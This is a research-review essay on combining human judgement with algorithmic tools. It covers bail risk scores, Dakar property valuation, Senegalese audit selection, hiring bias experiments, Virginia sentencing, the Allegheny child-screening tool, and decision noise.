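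The Dane County judge made fewer errors than the algorithm alone, but this does not necessarily contradict the findings of Angelova and colleagues. They tested only whether judges or the algorithm better ranked defendants by risk, whereas the recommendations in Dane County were too strict. A judge could rank defendants less accurately than an algorithm and still do better than a recommendation that is too harsh.

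### What the better judges knew

Angelova and colleagues then divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% probability of having done worse than the algorithm. The stronger group contained everyone else, probably including some who also did worse. Even so, the stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

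The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the recorded data in almost the same way. For example, both were less likely to release people who were already on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest. Experience, sex, race and political affiliation did not distinguish the groups. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

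The stronger and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used private information, meaning anything not in the algorithm's data. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded data alone. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they took into account must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, so they would have improved by ignoring everything outside the algorithm's data.

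Some of this private information was in the risk report that judges received, which listed facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and telephone number, details of the charge, and any warnings from pretrial staff. The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or for whom staff had noted an aggravating factor, although both facts did predict misconduct.

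In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to demand money bail, while the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the four shifts after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, but the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

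The weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money from defendants with the same risk score, while the stronger judges made more use of supervision, no-contact orders and conditions related to drugs and alcohol. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, part of the stronger judges' advantage may have come from what they required of people after release rather than from better prediction.

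The facts that researchers could code from the reports, together with the recorded data, explain only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which the weaker judges fell short of the algorithm, and that estimate is imprecise. The study also provides little evidence on the value of meeting a defendant, because judges in this city usually decided from the report before the hearing and then announced the decision by video in less than five minutes.

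A court that tried to let only its best judges override the algorithm would sometimes exclude a good judge and include a bad one. Judges' performance was fairly stable. On average, a judge who did 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half of his or her cases would do about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with more than three years of data.

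Only about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. These tended to be the more accurate judges. There was no sign that the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

Studies of other professions have had mixed results. According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit their own case, but the finding doesn't show that they were right to depart from it.

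### Valuing property in Dakar

An experiment in Senegal compared three degrees of human involvement in setting a property tax. Owners owe an annual tax based on the rent their property would earn. Because most rental agreements are informal and the authorities learn of few sales, officials traditionally visited each property and used their judgement to estimate that rent. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested alternatives during Dakar's first digital property tax census, which ran mainly from 2021 to 2023.

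In one experiment, 94 neighbourhoods with about 41,600 properties were randomly assigned to two valuation methods. In half of the neighbourhoods, officials had discretion. They asked occupants about the rent if they could, and otherwise estimated it. The other half used a mixed method, in which officials recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence and whether there was a balcony. An algorithm combined these with the location and the built area from satellite images to calculate a value, which the officials did not see.

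The researchers also valued the same properties with a full rule, which used only location and built area and needed nothing from the officials. Professional assessors still supplied the number of floors, but a version that left this out led to similar conclusions.

To measure accuracy, Knebelmann and colleagues hired licensed assessors to value a sample of properties independently. Outcomes were therefore available for all three methods, without the selective labels that trouble studies of bail. The results for 2,289 properties were:

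| | Discretion | Mixed method | Full rule | Tax code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error compared with discretion | – | 45% smaller | 56% smaller | – |
| Spread of tax rates, relative to the median | 143% | 60% | 46% | – |
| Median tax rate, cheapest fifth | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Median tax rate, most expensive fifth | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% | 8.6% |

The spread of tax rates measures horizontal equity, the principle that owners of similar properties should pay similar amounts. The median rates measure vertical equity, the principle that owners of more expensive properties should pay more. Under discretion, owners of the cheapest homes paid more than twice the share of their property's value that owners of the most expensive homes paid. For the expensive properties, the full rule came closest to the rates in the tax code, and it was the most consistent overall.

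Officials made the mixed method worse without overriding anything, because they often recorded the features wrongly. When assessors supplied the 18 features, the formula that used them was slightly more accurate than the full rule. Officials' errors, especially in recording the type of wall cladding, which had six categories, more than cancelled the benefit of the extra information.

The evidence suggests that officials undervalued expensive houses out of ignorance rather than corruption. They also undervalued expensive properties when researchers showed them photographs in a test where the officials had nothing to gain. Knebelmann reports in *Adopting an algorithm improves tax equity* that their average estimate for one high-end property would have moved it from the top fifth of the market to the middle fifth. In the field, they undervalued expensive properties by similar amounts whether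 or not they had met the owner.

The officials did use private information, but not always well. In the photograph test, they valued the same property 31% lower when researchers described the owner as retired. Retired people are seen as vulnerable in Senegal, but those in the study had neither cheaper properties nor lower incomes. Knebelmann and colleagues also found that adding the officials' own valuations to the algorithm would have made little difference to its accuracy, so the officials apparently knew little about property values beyond what location, size and visible features already showed.

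Their one advantage was with the cheapest fifth of properties, which they typically valued at 83% of market value, while both algorithms typically overvalued them by more than 20%. Even for these properties, the algorithms' errors were smaller on average. But a government may consider overtaxing the owner of a cheap home worse than undertaxing them by the same amount. In that case, Knebelmann and colleagues suggest using discretion for the cheapest fifth and the full rule for everything else. The threshold for overrides shifts for the same reason when one kind of error is worse than another.

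In the experiment, Knebelmann and colleagues used the assessors' valuations both to build the algorithms and to judge the results, so an algorithm could score well by copying the assessors' mistakes. They tested the algorithms on properties not used to build them, which rules out simple memorisation but not a bias that all assessors share. They also rebuilt the algorithms with values from surveys of owners and tenants. Those versions were less accurate but still appeared to do better than discretion, although not every comparison was statistically significant.

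### Choosing firms to audit in Senegal

The same tax administration took part in another experiment with the opposite result. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) studied how Senegal chooses which firms to audit. Tax inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme, and an algorithm that scored firms by risk selected the other half. In the plan for the study, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) wrote that inspectors may have valuable private information about firms, but that the freedom to use it also gives them room to discriminate.

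In the September 2025 version, inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out audits that the algorithm had selected, and those audits detected 89% less evasion. The revised figures in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) are 17 percentage points and 47%. In both versions, the algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

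The estimate of evasion has changed a good deal during the project. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer reported that both methods detected a similar amount, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less staff. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a World Bank check of the revised study, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code and reproduced every result in the main part of the paper. That confirms the calculations, but it can't establish which way of measuring evasion is best. The finding that inspectors were less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits is more reliable, because it has barely changed since the 2024 abstract.

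### Why did the two experiments turn out differently?

The two teams had very different data. Knebelmann and colleagues built their algorithm from 4,916 professional valuations, so the formula learned from examples of what it had to predict. They note that the audit team had no such examples, because nobody knows how much tax a firm is evading before an audit. The audit algorithm was therefore more like a checklist based on international practice than a prediction learned from past cases.

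Bachas and colleagues also attribute their result partly to the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm, trained on data instead of following a fixed checklist, would have detected only moderately more evasion. Better data might have helped more. In Italy, where tax records are richer, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues estimate in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. However, they calculated this from past audits, and no inspector had to act on the algorithm's choices.

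The officials also differed in experience. The property census relied on temporary staff with four days of training, most of whom had never worked for the tax administration before. The audit programme relied on experienced inspectors, and Bachas and colleagues give their expertise as another reason for the result. Knebelmann and colleagues draw the same contrast. The explanation is plausible, but it remains an inference because neither experiment compared experienced and inexperienced officials doing the same job.

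Private information probably also matters more for detecting tax evasion than for valuing buildings. Location and size account for most of a building's value, and a satellite can record both. Firms try to keep evasion out of the records. An inspector may have heard that a company runs a second set of books or does more business than it declares, which a risk score based on tax returns would not include. The experiment does not show that inspectors used such knowledge. *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the study, suggests that inspectors may simply have chosen larger firms, which evaded tax at about the same rate as the algorithm's choices but owed more money because of their size.

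Effort is another explanation, and it could change how we interpret the audit result. In the property census, the calculated value became the tax value with no further work by the official, whereas an audit requires an inspector to open the case, examine the accounts and pursue the firm. Inspectors could therefore reject the algorithm's choices without formally overriding them, by not opening the cases. According to Brockmeyer's abstract, differences in the firms' recorded characteristics could not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the audits the algorithm selected.

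The inspectors' reasons are unknown. They may have known that some of the algorithm's cases were hopeless, preferred firms where they expected a large recovery, or resented being told whom to audit. Their effort also affects measured success, because a half-hearted audit finds less evasion even at a firm that evades a lot. In the property experiment, independent assessors provided the benchmark, so the officials' attitude to the algorithm could not affect it.

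The IGC, a research centre for economic development, concludes from the audit experiment that the main obstacle was implementation. Bachas and colleagues put more weight on expertise, the complexity of the task and the data. If the IGC is right, the tax administration could get much more from the same algorithm by ensuring that inspectors complete the audits it selects. But completing more of them would only send inspectors to more of the wrong firms if the data are the main problem. Assigning cases without telling inspectors who or what had selected them would help to separate the two explanations, since inspectors could not then neglect a case merely because an algorithm had chosen it.

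## Does combining people and algorithms reduce discrimination?

Combining people and algorithms can narrow or widen gaps between groups. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, racial gaps in child protection narrowed after call screeners began to see a risk score. In a European experiment, hiring and lending professionals favoured women when deciding alone but men when advised by a biased algorithm. Results vary partly because disparities can enter a combined decision in four ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

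### Where the disparities come from

An algorithm can make more mistakes about one group than about another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies which found that pretrial risk tools generally predict about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. The review judged the tools by predictive parity, which requires that people with the same risk label reoffend at the same rate whatever their group, but a tool can meet this standard and still fail a different one.

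Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and that 500 people in A and 200 in B would reoffend. A tool labels 500 people in A and 200 in B as high risk, and 60% of these labels are correct in each group. The tool then wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people in A who would not reoffend (40%) and 80 of the 800 in B (10%), so such a person is four times as likely to be labelled high risk in A as in B. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool normally cannot have both equally accurate high-risk labels and equal rates of wrongly labelling people who would not reoffend.

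An algorithm's training data can also contain a disparity. Arrest records depend partly on where police patrol, so a tool that predicts arrests will partly predict where police patrol. This bias is harder to detect than ordinary error because researchers usually test a tool against the same kind of record it learned from, so a tool that has learned a biased pattern will look accurate.

People can add a disparity by overriding the algorithm more often for one group than for another. Suppose an algorithm gives 1,000 people in each of two groups the same low risk score and recommends releasing them all. If judges override 10% of the recommendations in one group and 20% in the other, they detain 100 people from the first group and 200 from the second.

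The same numbers can arise even if every judge treats the two groups alike. For example, a lenient court might override 4% of release recommendations and a strict court 24%, regardless of the defendant's group. If 700 people recommended for release from the first group go to the lenient court and 300 to the strict one, the courts detain 28 + 72 = 100 of them. If 200 from the second group go to the lenient court and 800 to the strict one, the courts detain 8 + 192 = 200. This unequal adherence between offices is mostly what Albright found in Kentucky, where judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less.

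Racial disparities can arise when individual judges override an algorithm differently by race, or when some courts follow it more often than others. Training judges to ignore race would help in the first case but not the second, where the remedy is to make the courts' practices more alike.

The apparent size of a disparity also depends on how researchers measure it. In both examples the gap is 10 percentage points, and the second group's detention rate is twice the first group's. If the judges halved all their overrides, the gap would shrink to 5 points but the ratio would still be two. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) prove a more extreme result for agencies that help people strictly in order of priority, where the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as resources run out. Their analysis is purely mathematical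 and includes no human decision-maker, but it is a reason to check which measure is behind any claim that a gap has grown or shrunk.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals correct biased advice. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants. For the hiring task, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back.

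The researchers used these results to build two kinds of algorithm. The "fair" one predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" one also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. They had advice from the fair algorithm, the generic one, or neither. They earned more if the applicants they picked did well. The screen showed how each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade. The instructions warned people who used the generic algorithm that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

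Gaudeul and colleagues measured how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed the chance of selection when age, education, income and interview score were equal. Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair algorithm showed no gender preference, while those who used the generic one favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair algorithm did not reduce bias by nationality, and we can't tell from the experiment why it reduced only gender bias.

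Despite the warning, the professionals followed the two algorithms equally often, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. This weak influence was still enough to reverse the gender gap, because the generic algorithm consistently pushed choices towards men.

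The paper concludes that people overrode the fair algorithm to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. Its results suggest a simpler explanation than this selective adherence, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with fair advice, generic advice or no advice. A manager who prefers men will agree more often with an algorithm that favours men even if he never looks at it. The algorithms seem to have influenced the professionals' choices without changing how much their own preferences mattered.

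The stakes were a few euros, and real employers don't hire people to add up numbers. The researchers also tested their algorithms only on the 528 people whose data they had used to build them, so chance differences in that group may partly explain why the generic algorithm favored men. This matters little when judging whether professionals resist biased advice, but it makes the experiment poor evidence on whether gender predicts performance.

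In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that a human check is not enough to prevent discrimination, and recommends monitoring outcomes and showing decision-makers data about their own possible biases. Those proposals are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

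### Can explanations of bias help?

The European professionals received only a general warning. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a more specific one on 48 non-expert US adults. The participants decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates, whose criminal histories the researchers had balanced across race and sex.

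Each participant made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation from a simulated AI system, and some with both a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the system supposedly was, against whom, and which characteristics contributed to the bias. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the researchers generated the charts with random numbers, so neither contained useful information about a candidate.

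To measure disparity, Daish and colleagues calculated how accurate each participant was for Black and for white candidates and took the size of the difference, ignoring its direction. They did the same for men and women. The average gaps fell sharply, and they concluded that the charts had made people fairer. But participants also made more decisions in each successive condition, and that alone would shrink the gaps:

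| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Measured accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Measured accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

The last row is a calculation for people who are right 60% of the time regardless of the candidate's race or sex. Average accuracy was close to 60% in all three conditions. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points without any prejudice. With 16 candidates in each group, lucky and unlucky guesses even out more.

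The measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are not good evidence that participants were biased in any condition, or that the charts helped. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the experiment showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would solve the problem. The charts may still help, but participants found the system harder to use with them.

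### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences. The guidelines recommended keeping people with low scores out of jail or prison, but judges could disregard the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that fewer than half of the people with this recommendation avoided incarceration.

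The score did influence judges. Defendants who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it. But people with the same score could still get quite different sentences. An appendix by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) reports how sentence length varied with personal characteristics, here converted from logarithms into percentages:

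| Defendant | Difference at the same risk score | Difference after further adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 27% longer | 13% longer |
| Female | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Young | 25% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 4% shorter (could be chance) | 7% shorter |

The adjustments in the last column control for the guidelines' recommended sentence, the judge, and a second risk score that included race as a predictor. The recommended sentence accounts for about two-fifths of the original racial difference, presumably because it reflects the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record. Comparing defendants with the same judge then changes the difference only slightly. Virginia therefore looks unlike Kentucky, where the racial gap came mostly from differences between judges.

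The remaining 13% could be discrimination. The second risk score makes it unlikely that Black defendants got longer sentences because they were more likely to reoffend than their original scores suggested, but private information could still explain part of the difference.

These figures show who got longer sentences once the score was in use, but not whether the score caused the differences. To estimate the score's effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentences for people eligible for a score with changes for people who were not. They found no evidence that racial disparities grew across the state, but the estimates are imprecise. With six years of data, the change in sentence length for Black defendants relative to others could plausibly be anything from a 2% decrease to a 15% increase.

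Disparities did increase in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they fared worse when judges relied more on the scores. Judges in those courts were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. These findings are less certain than the statewide result because they come from the 2019 version of the study and from a subset of courts that the researchers selected by how strongly judges responded to the score.

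Judges had the opposite effect on disparities by age. The score counted youth as a risk factor, and its introduction raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Sentence length rose by 12% in relative terms, compared with an estimated 53% under full adherence. The abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), lists longer sentences for young people among the drawbacks of strict adherence and less incarceration as a benefit.

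Judges gave young defendants shorter sentences than older defendants with the same risk score. Stevenson and Doleac link this leniency to a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for lighter punishment, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Whether it reduced discrimination depends on which defendants should be treated alike. The shorter sentences were unequal treatment if defendants need only be equally likely to reoffend, but not necessarily if they must also be equally blameworthy.

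Another study of real judges also found mixed results. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research in which algorithmic recommendations narrowed the sentencing gap between men and women. Judges treated Black and white offenders about equally harshly based on their risk scores alone, but racial bias persisted when judges overrode recommendations of probation for low-risk offenders.

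### Child protection in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has about 1.2 million residents. About 13.5% of them are Black, but more than half of the reports to the county's child protection service involve a Black child. Call screeners decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which produces a score from 1 to 20 based on records from the courts, jail, child protection and other county services. These screeners are the hotline workers who were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

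The AFST does not use race, but critics have worried that it could still reinforce racial disparities. Similar concerns have led some other places to drop plans for predictive tools, according to an Associated Press review on the Pulitzer Center website. One concern is that the AFST predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates, and that decision may itself be biased. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites Michigan research which found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If removals in Pennsylvania follow the same pattern, the tool will have learned it.

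*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and found that the screeners reduced the racial disparity. A summary by GroupLens (2022), a research group, gives an example of how this might happen. One screener looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. If Black parents are more likely to have old convictions, discounting those convictions will narrow the gap even if the screener never thinks about race.

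Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The objection has some merit, because for most reports the AFST gives a score but no recommendation. Anyone who simulates its decisions therefore has to choose a cut-off, and the disparity will depend on that choice. But the comparison is still relevant to whether disparities would grow if screeners had less freedom to depart from the score, a question officials may face.

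Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared the combined decisions with those that screeners made alone before August 2016, when the county introduced the tool. They used 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the change, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving a Black child. The gap was 6 points among reports to which the researchers retrospectively gave the same score. Both gaps shrank by about 3 points after the tool was introduced.

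The racial gap in removals within three months of a report also fell by 1.7 points, or nearly half. This is informative because the investigators who visit families do not see the score and work in different offices from the screeners. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, so the score plays no part in that decision. The racial gap in removals narrowed for neglect reports relative to abuse reports, so a general change in how the county treated Black families is unlikely to explain the narrowing. The same comparison cannot be made for the decision to investigate, because the county investigates all abuse reports.

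Most of the change came from reports with the highest scores. When a score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the default is to investigate, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. The difference in how screeners treated Black and white families also varied less from screener to screener. This suggests that the default reduced unequal overrides and made adherence more even across screeners.

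NCCPR (2019), a US advocacy group, accepts that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations but objects to how this happened. A gap can narrow because the county investigates fewer Black families or because it investigates more white ones, and an investigation can be frightening and intrusive for a family that has done nothing wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the gap narrowed by 3.3 points whether or not they adjust for differences between years and months, but the adjustment changes which of these explanations fits better. In a simple comparison of the periods before and after the tool, the investigation rate fell by about 4 points for reports with Black children and by less than 1 point for reports with white children. With the adjustment, the rate fell by less than 1 point for reports with Black children and rose by 2.5 points for reports with white children.

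More investigations of white families would be easier to defend if they found children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that unnecessary investigations and missed cases both became less common for both races. However, they judge errors by whether a court later removed the child, so an investigation that led to an unjustified removal would count as a success. Two of the researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, which is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the analysis.

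A randomised trial elsewhere in the United States provides stronger causal evidence. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Grimon and Mills (2022) randomly gave child protection workers access to a risk score. Access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries and narrowed racial disparities in contact with child protection services, especially among low-risk children. Only 4% of the children involved with the service were Black, so the trial provides limited evidence about race. The workers received the score only as information, whereas in Allegheny County the score set a default.

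### What determines the direction?

A simple model helps to explain why the results differ. Suppose that people acting alone would detain a share h of a group, that the algorithm would detain a share a, and that people adopt the algorithm's answer in a share w of cases, regardless of what they would have decided themselves. Then

share detained = (1 − w) × h + w × a.

If people adopt an algorithm's answer in the same share of cases for two groups, the gap between the groups will lie between the people's gap and the algorithm's. For example, suppose judges would detain 30% of one group and 20% of the other, while the algorithm would detain 22% and 18%. If the judges adopt the algorithm's answer in half of each group's cases, they will detain 26% and 19%. This reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to 7, compared with 4 for the algorithm alone.

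Whether an algorithm reduces discrimination therefore depends as much on how biased officials already are as on the algorithm itself. A mildly biased algorithm can reduce disparities if the officials using it are more biased than it is, but increase them if they are less biased. In Senegal, officials had valued houses in a way that heavily favoured the owners of expensive ones, so the formulas had a lot of room to improve on them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and co-authors in which an algorithm's bail decisions reduced both crime and racial disparities, but the simulation assumed that courts would follow the algorithm.

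If people follow an algorithm's advice more often for one group than for another, they can create a disparity where neither they nor the algorithm had one. Suppose judges on their own would detain 30% of each group and the algorithm would detain 10% of each. If judges adopt the algorithm's answer in half of the cases in one group but only a quarter in the other, they will detain 20% of the first group and 25% of the second. Both groups are detained less often than before, but there is now a gap of 5 percentage points between them.

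Unequal adherence can also make the gap in the combined decisions smaller than the gap that either the people or the algorithm would produce alone. This may have happened in Allegheny County. Cheng and colleagues found a smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found a smaller gap than screeners had produced alone. If both are right, the screeners must have tended to depart from the score in cases where doing so narrowed the gap, rather than at random and equally for both groups. The screener who ignored the old prison term may have done this. The two studies used different methods, so this conclusion is tentative.

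The model leaves out the important possibility that seeing a score may change what people care about. In an experiment by Green and Chen, reported in Government Technology, seeing predictions about defendants led participants, who were not judges, to give more weight to the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Because they were more likely to consider Black defendants high risk, their decisions became more unequal by race. They didn't seem to notice that their priorities had changed. Inequality could grow this way even if the predictions were accurate and everyone followed them equally for both groups. Judges already think about risk every day, so a score might change their priorities less.

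In real courts, the effects on disparities have usually been small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that risk scores had no significant effect on judges' error rates in Dane County's randomised trial, and that this held across race and gender. They also cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence that risk assessment changed racial disparities, although few of the studies were of high quality. This is what we would expect if judges change few decisions in response to the scores, because a tool with little influence can't do much to increase or reduce disparities.

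The difficulty of overriding the algorithm may also help predict whether disparities shrink or grow. In Kentucky and Virginia, the recommendations offered leniency that judges could easily refuse, and white defendants benefited more in at least some courts. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the default for the highest scores, and the racial gap narrowed most in those cases. The comparison is only suggestive, because courts and child protection services differ in many other ways. A default that is hard to override also enforces any disparities built into the algorithm. If Virginia's judges had needed permission to depart from the score, they might have treated Black and white defendants more equally, but they would also have sent many more young people to prison.

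## Are similar cases treated more alike?

An algorithm's advice makes decisions more alike when officials all rely on it to about the same degree. If some follow it and others ignore it, the outcome still depends on which official handles the case, and the advice can even increase the variation. A bail experiment and an online study suggest that advice can make different people's decisions more alike, but few studies have measured this directly. Officials who rely on the same algorithm also repeat its mistakes.

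### Kinds of noise

Noise can occur between decision-makers, for example when one judge jails 20% of defendants and a colleague jails 40% of a similar group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases. The courts had assigned these cases at random, which gives each judge a similar mix, so the cases can't explain such large gaps.

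Noise can also arise within one person's decisions. A Los Angeles Review of Books review of *Noise*, the book by Daniel Kahneman, Cass Sunstein and Olivier Sibony, mentions a judge's mood and the weather as possible causes. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which pathologists assessed the same biopsies at different times. The correlation between their own earlier and later assessments was only 0.61, where perfect consistency would give 1.

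Finally, decision-makers may rank cases differently. Suppose two judges each jail 3 of the same 10 defendants. There is no noise if they choose the same 3, but if they choose entirely different people, the outcome for 6 of the 10 defendants depends on which judge hears the case, even though both judges jail people at the same rate.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* looked for such differences in Harris County, Texas. For each judge, the researchers collected all the simple decision trees (short sequences of questions about a case) that reproduced the judge's bail decisions almost as well as the best one, then applied them to other judges' cases. Judge 16's trees failed to explain the decisions of judges 1 and 8, while some other pairs of judges were more alike. However, a tree may also fit another judge's cases badly because that judge sees different kinds of defendants.

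Noise within one judge is harder to measure, because a judge rarely decides the same case twice. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million US asylum decisions by 441 judges, suggests treating unpredictability as a possible sign of it. If the recorded facts of a case explain little of what a judge decides, something else must be influencing the decisions. That could be mood or fatigue, but it could also be private information the records leave out.

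Some differences between judges reflect their values. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a strict judge may be more willing than a lenient one to jail harmless people to prevent crime. Such differences are still noise if the law is supposed to apply one standard to everyone, but better predictions won't remove them.

### How reliance affects consistency

The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. It has two parts:

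mean squared error = (average error)² + variance.

The average error is bias in the statistical sense. The variance measures how far individual errors spread around that average, and its square root is the standard deviation. The identity holds because each error is the average error m plus a deviation d, so its square is m² + 2md + d². The deviations average to zero, so the middle term does too. The average squared error is therefore m² plus the variance, which is the average of d².

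Suppose that many officials read the same file and estimate how many hours of care a person needs each month. On their own, they are right on average, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 10 hours. An algorithm always gives an answer that is 6 hours too high. The officials could use the algorithm in different ways:

| | Average error | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
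| Officials alone | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Algorithm alone | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| Every official averages the two | 3 | 5 | 9 + 25 = 34 |
| Half follow the algorithm, half ignore it | 3 | 7.7 | (36 + 100) / 2 = 68 |

In the last two rows, the algorithm has the same average influence, and the estimates are 3 hours too high on average. But the total error is twice as large when half the officials follow the algorithm and half ignore it. Someone whose official follows the algorithm will get exactly 6 hours too many, while someone whose official ignores it could easily get 10 hours too many or too few. An auditor who measured only average reliance could not tell these two offices apart.

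The most consistent decisions would not be the most accurate. If every official followed the algorithm completely, all the noise would disappear, but the mean squared error would be 36. Giving the algorithm a weight of about 74% and the official's own estimate the remaining 26% would reduce the mean squared error to its minimum, about 26. This weighting leaves some noise but makes the average error smaller.

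Uneven reliance can also make decisions less consistent than they were without the algorithm. When half the officials follow an algorithm that is b hours too high, the variance is

50 + b² / 4.

The 50 comes from the officials who still decide alone, and the other term comes from the gap between the two groups. If b is 6, the variance is 59, well below the original 100. If b is 15, the variance is about 106, so the advice has added noise.

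### Noise among New York's bail judges

Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases to study noise in judges' decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, so comparing strict and lenient judges helped the researchers estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

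The additional people that strict judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If strict and lenient judges had agreed about who was risky, these additional detainees would have been the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. Judges released people with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. They released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of the people released from this group missed a court date.

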